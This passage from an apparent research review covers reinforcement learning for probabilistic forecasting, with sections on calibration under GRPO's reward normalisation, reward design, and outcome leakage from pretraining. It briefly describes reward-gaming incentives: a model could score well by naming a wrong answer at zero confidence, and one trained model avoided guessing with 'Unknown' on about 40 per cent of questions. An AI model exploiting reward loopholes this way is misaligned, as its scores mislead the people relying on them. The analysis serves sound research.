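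Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that, for large groups, the division weights each outcome's part of the update by one over the spread of its rewards. If the spread is four times as large for "no" as for "yes", the relative weights of "yes" and "no" change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.05. Training therefore pulls the forecast towards 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.94.

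The ratio of 1 to 4 is the same for every smooth proper score. At a forecast of 0.8, a small increase in the forecast raises the Brier reward by 0.4 times the increase if the event happens and lowers it by 1.6 times the increase if it doesn't. For the log score, the figures are 1.25 and 5. When the true probability is 0.8, a proper score makes 0.8 the best forecast, so a small increase must gain nothing on average. Since "yes" is then four times as common as "no", the gain on "yes" must be a quarter of the loss on "no".

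The target also moves as the student learns. Once the forecasts gather near 0.94, the spreads are in a ratio of about 1 to 16 and the target rises to 0.98. In this simplified calculation, the forecast settles only at 0 or 1, unless the true probability is exactly 0.5. A forecast that should be 0.3 first moves towards 0.16 and then lower.

The problem is smallest early in training, when a student's forecasts may still vary widely. Bereket and Leskovec simulated an event with a true probability of 0.7. The signals with the division were close to correct when the forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They favoured overconfident forecasts when the forecasts clustered around the true probability, and more strongly when the forecasts were already overconfident.

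For questions with more than two options, Ye and colleagues show that the target for each option is its true probability divided by the spread of its rewards, rescaled so that the targets sum to 1. The distribution becomes sharper, and therefore overconfident, if the more likely options have smaller spreads, as in the example. Otherwise it can flatten, or probability can move from one option to another. The proof assumes that all the answers in a group are based on the same articles, which isn't the case when the student does its own searching.

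### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on synthetic data with known probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, gave each category a random probability of "yes", and drew the answers from those probabilities. The model was a table that mapped each category to a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99, and its reward was the log score.

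With the division, the model forecast 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the spread, had ECEs of 0.005 and 0.002. All four methods had an accuracy of 75 per cent, counting any forecast above 0.5 as a "yes".

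Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on the results of real laboratory experiments to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly change a pattern of activity in other genes. On genes that weren't in the training data, the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 to 0.040 with the other methods. Accuracy was again almost the same, at 67 or 68 per cent. With the division, the score on validation data began to fall early in the run, but they kept training to see where the forecasts would end up. Stopping early would have produced a less overconfident model.

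Turtel and colleagues saw the same pattern on real events in their Polymarket study. With the division, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron.

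These shares don't measure calibration, since some Polymarket questions deserve an extreme forecast. The ECE, which is better evidence, was 0.054 for the model trained without the division on the larger dataset and 0.043 for the market. In this study, removing the division also made some answers switch between English and Chinese or contain gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and for missing explanations, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. With these penalties and the larger dataset, 13.1 per cent of forecasts were extreme.

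Ye and colleagues ran the most complete test on forecasting questions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, four times, using either the Brier or the log score as the reward, with or without the division. They tested the models on 797 forecasting tasks, with four forecasts per task. Most of the questions have several options, so the Brier scores range from 0 to 2.

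| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Unusable answers out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made it worse under both rewards. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, slightly better than the model trained on the log score with the division.

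Unusable answers received the worst score, 2, and account for about half of the 0.090 gap between the two models with the Brier reward. With the log reward, almost all of the gap comes from the probabilities. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts where both models had given usable answers, the models without the division still scored significantly better, but the share of questions on which the option given the highest probability was correct didn't differ significantly. The division mainly worsened reliability, the calibration part of Murphy's decomposition.

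Accuracy changed little in every test that measured it, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could miss the fault. Chandak and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all left out the division when training their final models.

### Rewarding the answer as well as the confidence

A yes/no question can be answered with a probability alone, but an open-ended question requires a name and a confidence. The reward therefore has to encourage the model both to find a likely name and to state its actual confidence in that name.

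With only the Brier score of the confidence, a student could get a perfect score by deliberately naming the wrong person with a confidence of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds 1 for a correct answer, which gives the score that Chandak and colleagues use for open-ended answers. If an answer has a probability s of being right, the student's average score is highest, at s², when the stated confidence is s. So the student does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its true probability.

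The log score can't replace the Brier score here. With 1 added for a correct answer, an honest guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right would score −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0. An honest guess would score better only if it had at least a 65 per cent chance of being right. A larger bonus would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the log score's expected penalty for uncertainty rises too steeply when the chance of being right is near zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for any bounded proper score if the bonus is large enough.

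Chandak and colleagues call this reward the Brier score and compare it with two others, accuracy alone (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one) and the sum of accuracy and their Brier score. Since that score already includes a point for correctness, the sum counts correctness twice. If the student states a confidence q, an answer that is right with probability s earns, on average,

s + 2sq − q² = s + s² − (q − s)².

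The best stated confidence is still s, but the reward for a good guess is much larger when s is small.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward, accuracy only | Average reward, their Brier score | Average reward, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

A student that answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of guessing earns 0. Under their Brier score, a guess that is right 10 per cent of the time earns at most 0.01 on average, when the student states a confidence of 10 per cent. If the stated confidence is above 20 per cent, the guess earns less than 0 on average. With the sum, the same guess earns more than "Unknown" on average as long as the stated confidence is below about 43 per cent.

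The model trained on the Brier score alone learned to avoid guessing. It answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence on about 40 per cent of the validation questions, compared with about 4 per cent for the model trained on the sum of accuracy and the Brier score. The model trained on the sum was more accurate and had the same Brier score. Training on accuracy alone produced a negative Brier score, worse than answering "Unknown" every time, because that reward does not discourage overconfidence.

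The validation set has only 207 questions, so a difference of a few points in accuracy could be chance, but a fall in "Unknown" answers from 40 to 4 per cent is too large to be chance. Chandak and colleagues also used these questions to choose the reward, but they tested the final model on different ones.

Damani and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. The model trained on their reward answered 62.1 per cent of test questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.03. The model trained on accuracy alone answered 63.0 per cent correctly and had an ECE of 0.37.

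The two studies probably got different results because their questions differed in difficulty. At around 60 per cent accuracy, finding a likelier answer raises the reward substantially even without the extra point. Qwen3-8B answered only about 20 per cent of Chandak and colleagues' validation questions correctly, and at that accuracy a better guess adds little reward. HotPotQA questions also have fixed answers, so the student's uncertainty comes from the missing paragraphs rather than from unresolved events.

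Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to estimate how likely the first model's answers were to be right. On HotPotQA, this nearly matched training with the calibrated reward, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.21, but on six other datasets it did worse, with 0.27 against 0.21. On familiar questions, the second model therefore provided part of the reward's benefit without changing the first model's training.

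Telling the model to reason about its uncertainty improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. The instruction lowered the ECE of the model trained on accuracy from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the calibrated reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that reasoning.

### Imitation before reinforcement

Both groups also tried training the student on another model's written reasoning before reinforcement learning. Chandak and colleagues collected forecasts and reasoning from Grok-3-Mini on 10,000 questions based on *Guardian* articles, for $15. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate these, then applied the usual reinforcement learning. It became more accurate and much better calibrated than the model trained without imitation, but its Brier score was slightly worse.

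Damani and colleagues used only 500 examples, in which DeepSeek-R1 analysed how certain each solution to a mathematics problem was. This lowered the model's ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model forgot some of its knowledge during the imitation stage. In both studies, the extra stage improved calibration but had drawbacks.

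### Several prediction dates for one event

Most of these studies ask the model being trained for one forecast per event. Ye and colleagues ask for forecasts on several dates, nearly four per event on average, and score each one against the event's outcome. Their training method, AlphaBet, lets the model search an archive of news published before the prediction date, read articles and run short calculations before each forecast.

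The questions come from *Forecast-Dojo*, which has the same lead author as the AlphaBet study and contains 1,568 Polymarket events with prediction dates and a matching news archive. After removing events with faulty dates or leaked answers, Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events with 3,965 prediction dates between August 2025 and February 2026. These dates all follow the release of GLM-4.5-Air in July 2025, so the model can't have read the outcomes in pretraining. They tested on 230 events from March to May 2026.

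| Model | Correct top choice | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 50.0% | 0.624 |

Training on several dates helped most for early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the market closed, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. The trained model was still much less accurate than the market, with an average log score 0.399 worse than that of the market price on the same date.

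One outcome can be used to score forecasts from several dates because each date has its own best forecast. In the SpaceX example, the best forecast was 0.3 before the preliminary test and 0.5 or 0.1 after it, depending on the test result, and the launch outcome is a fair label for both dates. But the 3,965 tasks share only 1,028 outcomes, so the student learns less about how often events happen than it would from 3,965 separate events.

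Ye and colleagues also tested a version that keeps a notebook from one date to the next. It scored 0.630, no better than starting afresh each time, and each training step took about 2.3 times as long. The notebook probably didn't help because the reward for each date depends only on that date's forecast, so the model isn't rewarded for notes that improve later forecasts. *Forecast-Dojo* similarly found, with 12 models, that a notebook reduced the cost of research but didn't consistently improve the forecasts. Access to research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models.

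### Better evidence or better probabilities

A model that does its own research can miss useful articles, which Ye and colleagues call the information gap, or misjudge the articles it finds, which they call the reporting gap. They prove that, under a proper score, its expected loss compared with an ideal forecaster is the sum of the two gaps, provided no later information leaks in.

Suppose SpaceX has already carried out its test, but the student doesn't find the report. The ideal forecast is 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the test result, and the best forecast from the student's own articles is still 0.3. On the yes/no Brier scale, the information gap is 0.2², or 0.04. If the student answers 0.6, the reporting gap is 0.3², or 0.09. The ideal forecaster's expected score is 0.17, so the student's is 0.17 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.30.

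The proof doesn't show which gap training reduces. To measure this, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained and the trained model had found for each test question. They gave each set to four models that couldn't search and compared the resulting Brier scores.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found by untrained model | Articles found by trained model | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
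| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four models forecast better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with the articles that the trained model had found. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 weren't part of the training, so the articles must have been more useful in general. With the same articles, the trained GLM-4.5-Air beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060. About four fifths of the total improvement of 0.074 in this test came from better use of the evidence, and one fifth came from finding better evidence.

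Some of the trained model's apparent gain in using evidence is better calibration. With no articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every option the same probability, while the trained model scored 0.765, about as good as equal probabilities. Training therefore taught the model to be less confident when it knew little, which a correction fitted to the untrained model's forecasts might also have achieved. The trained model's advantage was larger with articles than without, so it probably also learned to read the evidence better.

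The improvement was larger in the full test, at 0.105. One reason may be that unusable answers scored 2 in the full test, while in the article test they were scored as if they gave each outcome the same probability.

Organising the research better can also improve forecasts without any training. Ye and colleagues gave the untrained GLM-4.5-Air BLF, a method from Kevin Murphy's 2026 paper *Agentic Forecasting Using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, in which the model keeps an explicit record of its probabilities and updates it as it reads. This lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.671, an improvement more than half as large as the one from training. However, BLF averages four forecasts before scoring, which usually helps, while the other models' forecasts were scored individually.

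### OpenForecaster's recipe on a larger model

Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with the procedure that Chandak and colleagues had used for OpenForecaster. They generated 52,183 new open-ended questions from news articles, supplied up to five passages with each, and used the sum of accuracy and the Brier score as the reward. On Forecast-Dojo, accuracy rose from 41.6 to 42.8 per cent, but the Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. On the questions from the FutureX benchmark, accuracy rose from 51.3 to 52.6 per cent and the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583. AlphaBet reached an accuracy of 57.9 per cent and a Brier score of 0.528 on the same FutureX questions.

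Ye and colleagues point out that the recipe trains the model on passages chosen in advance, while their test requires it to search. After this training, the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4, so it had less evidence.

The answer format may explain some of the recipe's worse Brier score. The recipe teaches the model to give one answer and one confidence, but Forecast-Dojo needs a probability for every option, so Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other options. For example, a model might believe that two candidates have chances of 0.40 and 0.35 and that five others have 0.05 each. It would name the first with a confidence of 0.40, and the conversion would give 0.10 to each of the other six. This would add 0.075 to its expected Brier score, more than twice the 0.034 by which the recipe's score worsened. The test therefore shows only that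 the recipe suits this kind of test less well, not that it teaches worse judgement.

### Repeated passes over the same questions

Turtel and colleagues used each training question only once because they found that repeated passes made the model memorise the outcomes, but they give no figures for this.

Other studies made repeated passes over their training data and still improved on new questions. Chandak and colleagues trained for five passes over about 54,000 questions and found no notable difference between chronological and random order. Bereket and Leskovec trained for 16 passes over the gene experiments, and the three methods without the division did best on validation data after the fifteenth pass. Judging by their batch sizes, Ye and colleagues covered their training tasks two to four times in a run of 120 steps.

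The studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Gene experiments give similar results when repeated, so memorising them does less harm than memorising the result of a single election. Dividing by the spread may also matter. It pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1, as memorisation does, so a developer who used both the division and repeated passes over the data could easily blame the wrong one. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiment, all four runs repeated the data equally often, but the validation score fell early only in the run that divided by the spread.

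Chandak and colleagues, Bereket and Leskovec, and Ye and colleagues also used validation questions to choose which version of the model to keep. This let them discard versions that had begun to memorise, which limits the damage from overfitting but doesn't show that five passes are better than one.

Repetition also complicates AlphaBet's comparison between one date per event and several. Both versions had the same training budget, but the version with one date had only 1,028 tasks, so it trained on each task almost four times as often, or roughly 7 to 15 times in a run of 120 steps. Its worse score could come from fewer dates, more repetition, or both. Training on 3,965 separate events with one date each would show how much of the benefit comes from the dates.

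## Experiments that measure what a model already knew from pretraining

A model can memorise outcomes through repeated passes over its forecasting training data, but it may also have read about them earlier, in its pretraining text. If that text includes reports of an event, the model can partly recall the outcome even when the question and the articles don't reveal it. This recall inflates the model's test scores and, when it happens during training, makes the model worse at forecasting.

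### How leaked questions distort training

Suppose a student model has a vague memory of how its training questions turned out. It doesn't recall any particular report, but it favours one answer to each question, and that answer is right 90 per cent of the time. Under a proper scoring rule, the model gets its best expected score by giving that answer a probability of 0.9, so training moves it towards 0.9.

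The student can't have any such memory of a real future event. One answer will still seem more likely, but that impression now comes only from the articles, and suppose it is right 60 per cent of the time. If the student keeps saying 0.9, its expected Brier score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.

An accurate forecast of 0.6 would score 0.24. Answering 0.5 every time, which takes no knowledge of the questions, would score 0.25, and the student now does worse than that.

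| Expected Brier score | Student says 0.9 | Student says 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| New questions | 0.33 | 0.24 |

If a developer's training and test questions have both leaked, the developer would see the score improve from 0.18 to 0.09 while the model's real forecasts got worse.

The damage depends on how many training questions leaked. If a share f of them leaked and the student can't tell which, the favoured answer is right in 0.6 + 0.3f of all training questions. Learning that probability adds 0.09f² to the student's expected score on new questions. The increase is about 0.001 if a tenth of the questions leaked, and about 0.02 if half did. If the student can recognise the leaked questions, perhaps by their dates, it can learn to rely on its memory only for those, and the increase shrinks. Training on those questions is still wasted, though, because the student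 scores well on them without learning to read the articles.

Chandak and colleagues' model became worse at forecasting when they trained it on questions that contained their own answers. Experiments on memories from pretraining mostly measure how those memories make tests less reliable, rather than how they affect training.

### Why scores before and after the cutoff can't settle the matter

The usual check for this kind of leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. A much better score on the earlier events suggests that the model remembered them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that models can fail this check without remembering anything. They tested five leading models on resolved questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark. For each model, they kept only questions that had resolved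 at least 30 days after its documented cutoff, and split these into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score relative to the crowd's forecast.

A model's forecasts get worse with distance from its training cutoff even if nothing leaked, because its knowledge goes out of date. A model whose training text ends in August has a good idea in September of who holds which office and which bills are pending. By the following March, some of that is wrong. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency, and it is a legitimate advantage on questions about events soon after the cutoff.

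Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on events before its cutoff and 0.20 on events after it. Without any memory of the outcomes, it might have scored 0.20 on the earlier events too, in which case leakage improved its score by 0.05. Or it might still have scored 0.15 because its knowledge of that period was fresher. Zhang and Stadie prove that the forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish these cases. They are consistent with any amount of leakage from 0 to 0.85, the distance from 0.15 to the worst possible score, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and the model's memory of the outcomes may have compensated.

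### How much a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie also modelled how a memory changes a single forecast. They assume that it pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value, the one the model would give without the memory, towards the outcome Y (1 or 0):

P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × Y.

The weight w is 0 if the model remembers nothing and 1 if it knows the answer. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the Brier score falls from its honest value b to (1 − w)²b. The improvement is

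b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w).

When w is 0.5, the factor w(2 − w) is 0.75, so a partial memory gives three quarters of the improvement from a complete one. Suppose the forecast without any memory of the outcome is 0.3 and the event happens.

| Weight of the memory, w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 75% |
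| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The improvement also depends on b, which is large only when the outcome was surprising. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, perfect memory of the outcome could improve the score by at most 0.01. The average leakage rate over a whole test is therefore a poor measure of the inflation, because a few well-reported surprises can account for most of it.

The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. In the example, an attempt that moves halfway from the honest forecast to the remembered outcome earns 0.37 more than an honest attempt at the same question, so GRPO would strongly reinforce it. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, the difference would be less than 0.01. So the surprising events in a leaked training set do the most to make a student rely on its memory.

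The formula doesn't account for misleading memories. A model might have been trained on several reports of a planned merger but not on the later report that the deal collapsed, and its memory would then make its forecast less accurate.

### Two ways to estimate the inflation

Because the scores alone aren't enough, Zhang and Stadie use information from outside the test. One method, a regression discontinuity design, relies on a known cutoff date. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If the average Brier score is 0.17 for events just before that date and 0.21 for events just after it, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.04.

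The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. It underestimates leakage if the pretraining text contains few articles from its last weeks, or if some events that resolved after the cutoff were practically decided before it. Extending the estimate to much older events requires an assumption about how the model's score without leakage would have changed over time, and that assumption failed when Zhang and Stadie checked it on programming problems.

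Their other method is a difference-in-differences estimate that compares the model with a control model that can't have seen the outcomes, such as one with an earlier cutoff. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.06 from the questions before its cutoff to those after it, and the control's worsens by 0.04 between the same two sets. The control's change reflects recency and any difference in difficulty, so the remaining 0.02 is the estimated leakage. A tester can add this estimate to the measured Brier score to adjust for leakage.

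The control has to benefit as much from recent knowledge as the tested model does, but it doesn't have to be as accurate. A weak model that gains little from recent knowledge might worsen by only 0.01, which would make the estimate 0.05 instead of 0.02.

Zhang and Stadie also asked each question in several wordings and looked for a pattern that partial memory should produce. This method can detect leakage but not measure it, and on real models it failed a stability check they had set in advance.

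### Models with planted leakage

To test whether the estimates can be trusted, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens of text. They mixed into this text news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions whose answers the original model was unsure of. The first copy's documents stated what had happened, while the second copy's covered the same topics with the outcomes removed, so both copies gained recent knowledge but only the first gained the answers. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

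With no documents, the copies scored about the same. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. A single article about an event can therefore affect a test slightly, and wide coverage affects it much more.

With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This is much as the formula predicts, but the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest fifth, where the model made less use of what it had read. There, w was 0.16, compared with about 0.5 on easier questions.

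The regression discontinuity method detected the leakage at the right date. The copy that had read the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. There was no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. The 0.052 jump was about twice the true average improvement on the planted questions, which was 0.024.

Part of the excess came from a side effect. The outcomes in the planted documents were 83 per cent "no", and the copy that had read them began to lean towards "no" in general. This hurt its forecasts slightly on the older questions and more on the newer ones, which widened the gap between them. Reading about past outcomes therefore made its forecasts of new events worse by shifting them towards the most common answer, rather than by causing misplaced confidence as in the 0.33 example.

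The experiment used one model and added the documents after its original pretraining. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models whose developers had inserted test questions into the pretraining text. The inflation again rose with the number of copies, and sixteen copies of a question added about 21 percentage points of accuracy. These were ordinary knowledge questions with no dates, so the results show how strongly repetition affects memory but can't test the methods for separating repetition from recency.

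### What the estimates find in frontier models

Zhang and Stadie then applied both methods to current models. They looked for a jump at the documented cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, compared with two models that had later cutoffs, and found no significant jump for any of the four. They also estimated leakage in five models by difference-in-differences, with GPT-5 as the control. Simply comparing scores before and after a date had suggested leakage in these models, but none of the difference-in-differences estimates was significantly positive. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate for their main target, Qwen3.5-35B, rose to 0.055, which was the error they had predicted a weak control would cause.

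One comparison did find leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with ForecastBench's archive of forecasts that two related models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, had made before the events resolved. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.057 to 0.124. However, only about 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the comparison with unrelated models had found a drop of 0.034, which wasn't significant. The planted experiment also suggests that the average inflation could be well below the size of the drop. Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a sign of contamination, not an accusation against the developer.

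Programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where contamination was already documented, provided a check that the method can find leakage in real models. Relative to other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solve rates 9 to 10 percentage points higher on problems released just before their own training cutoffs than on problems released just after. They showed no significant jump at any other date.

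The negative results rule out only large effects. The methods could reliably detect only leakage of at least about 0.05 to 0.11 on the Brier score, depending on the comparison. Outcome training improved the score by 0.025 in the Polymarket study of Turtel and colleagues, so a leak as large as that whole gain could go unnoticed. The test of Qwen3.5-35B could also miss leakage because the model's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026. Zhang and Stadie had to compare questions from before and after July 2025, and the model might have read about both groups, in which case leakage that affected them equally wouldn't appear in the result.

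### Models trained only on older text

Another way to keep a model from learning about later events is to pretrain it only on text from before a chosen date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced two such families, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. The 1999 models were trained with several passes over 7 billion tokens of text published before 2000. Each later model starts from the previous year's model and trains further on the new year's text.

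For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead trained twelve models from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by when a crawler saved them, which guarantees that the text existed by that date. Teaching a model to follow instructions can also leak later information, because modern example answers come from people who know about later events or models trained on text about them. To avoid this, Yan and colleagues had a language model write the examples using only the words of a document from the right period, plus simple connecting words.

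Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, trained a 109-million-parameter model only on text from 1976 to 1995, excluding both older and newer text. They wanted to avoid blending the meanings of different periods, since "running a program" once meant organising an event and later meant executing computer code. In a test comparing older and newer senses of words, the model predicted "token" more easily in a sentence about a token of gratitude than in one about a token for governing an online organisation.

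He and colleagues checked for leaks by asking their models who became president after each US election. No ChronoBERT model correctly named a first-term president elected after its cutoff. The 2020 model did name Donald Trump as the winner in 2024, which they attribute to a tendency to name recent or famous presidents. The test would catch large errors in how the text was dated, but six elections are too few to detect occasional articles from after the cutoff.

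### A modest bias or a large premium

He and colleagues used financial news to predict the next day's stock returns and concluded that leakage, which economists call lookahead bias, was modest. Yan and colleagues found a premium of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) for models trained on text from the period they were predicting. The two studies measured different things, so their results need not conflict.

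He and colleagues used a language model to turn each company's news into a list of numbers, then fitted a regression on past months to predict returns from those numbers. They bought the stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold those with the lowest. ChronoBERT, using only models from before the year being predicted, had a Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its variability) of 4.80. Llama 3.1, an ordinary model about 50 times larger, had 4.90, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The models are too different for this comparison to separate memory from ability, but He and colleagues also ran every ChronoBERT model over the whole period, and the later ones did about as well as the earlier ones.

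Yan and colleagues asked the model directly whether each of about 61,000 headlines was good, bad or neutral for the company's stock. A model that remembers a company's later troubles can let them influence its answer, whereas the regression of He and colleagues uses the language model only to represent the text. Yan and colleagues also compared models of the same family. For each headline, one label came from the model whose text ended the year before, and another came from the 2024 model. They then predicted the next day's return from the earlier model's label f and the difference between the two labels, l − f:

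β₁f + β₂(l − f) = (β₁ − β₂)f + β₂l.

The premium comes from β₂. Next-day returns were 26.4 basis points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in the difference. PIT, another date-limited family, whose models have 4 billion parameters, had a premium of 40.1 basis points.

The right-hand side of the equation shows that β₂ is also the weight on the 2024 model's label when the earlier model's label is already known. This weight can be positive even if the 2024 model hasn't memorized any outcomes. If two people read the same headline and each makes some mistakes, their opinions together predict the return better than either alone, so both get a positive weight. A better test would compare the models from one and two years before each headline, neither of which could have been trained on the outcome. If the later of these also earned a premium, part of the 26.4 basis points would not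 come from leakage. Yan and colleagues don't report such a test.

Their direct comparison gives a smaller difference. Labels from earlier models predicted a return of 28.3 basis points per standard deviation, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, and labels from the 2024 model predicted 33.0, with a ratio of 3.65. For PIT, the Sharpe ratio rose only from 3.37 to 3.52. ChronoGPT had no significant premium in the same test, but it also predicted returns poorly. These improvements, at most about a sixth, are much closer to the "modest" bias that He and colleagues describe. Some of the improvement may also come from later models reading text better, since the average score of the DatedGPT models on language tests rose from 39.4 for 2013 to 41.8 for 2024.

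### What small models can show

Date-limited models are small because suitable old text is limited and training a new model for every year is expensive. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, compared instruction-tuned versions of ChronoGPT with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. An automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT's answers 13 to 17 per cent of the time.

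He and colleagues therefore treat their models' performance as a lower bound on what an ordinary model could achieve without leakage. In a trading test, ChronoGPT had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 and an ordinary model 1.76, so at least 54 per cent of the ordinary model's result doesn't depend on leakage. The rest could come from leakage, better language skills or both. Kakhbod and Li recommend date-limited models mainly when the outcome goes beyond what the text states, such as the market's reaction to an earnings call. For summarising or classifying a document, they think a larger model's better understanding usually matters more than avoiding leakage.

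Small models are also useful for measuring how well a model can guess outcomes it has no memory of. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a quarter and a year between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2 per cent. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff couldn't have known the answer for any quarter from 2012 onward, but it scored an AUROC of 0.60 on those quarters, where random guessing should give 0.5. Its general expectations about dates happened to match the period, so a tester who expected 0.5 would have mistaken the higher score for memory.

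Seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on all 100 quarters. Six of them did significantly better than ChronoGPT models trained only on earlier text, which is good evidence that they remembered which years had strong growth. The 2024 ChronoGPT model, whose training text also covered the whole period, scored 0.64. The larger models' lead over it didn't remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the test can't show whether they remember more than a small model does.

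Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether this memory affected real forecasts. They used each model's reading of Federal Reserve documents to help estimate current growth, and compared ordinary models with date-limited ones. The ordinary models' errors ranged from 0.9 per cent larger to 3.4 per cent smaller than those of the date-limited models. With only 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.8 per cent. They recommend testing a model's memory directly, as with the questions about growth, because there are too few forecasts of economic data to reveal it.

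A model whose pretraining text ends in 2013 could also train on more than a decade of later events without any risk of remembering them, provided the articles it was given had correct dates. But a 1.3-billion-parameter model would probably be too weak to reason well about those articles. Even Qwen3-8B, which is larger, needed considerable help from retrieval in the study by Chandak and colleagues.

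### When does a model's knowledge end?

Estimating leakage and choosing safe training questions both depend on knowing the model's cutoff. Researchers can check OLMo-2's cutoff unusually directly because they can search its pretraining corpus. Arunkumar and colleagues searched it for 14-word passages from the Federal Reserve's statements and minutes, using only passages that hadn't appeared in any earlier Federal Reserve document. They found matches for 68 per cent of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 onward. The latest document they found was the statement of 2 November 2022, a year before the model's official cutoff.

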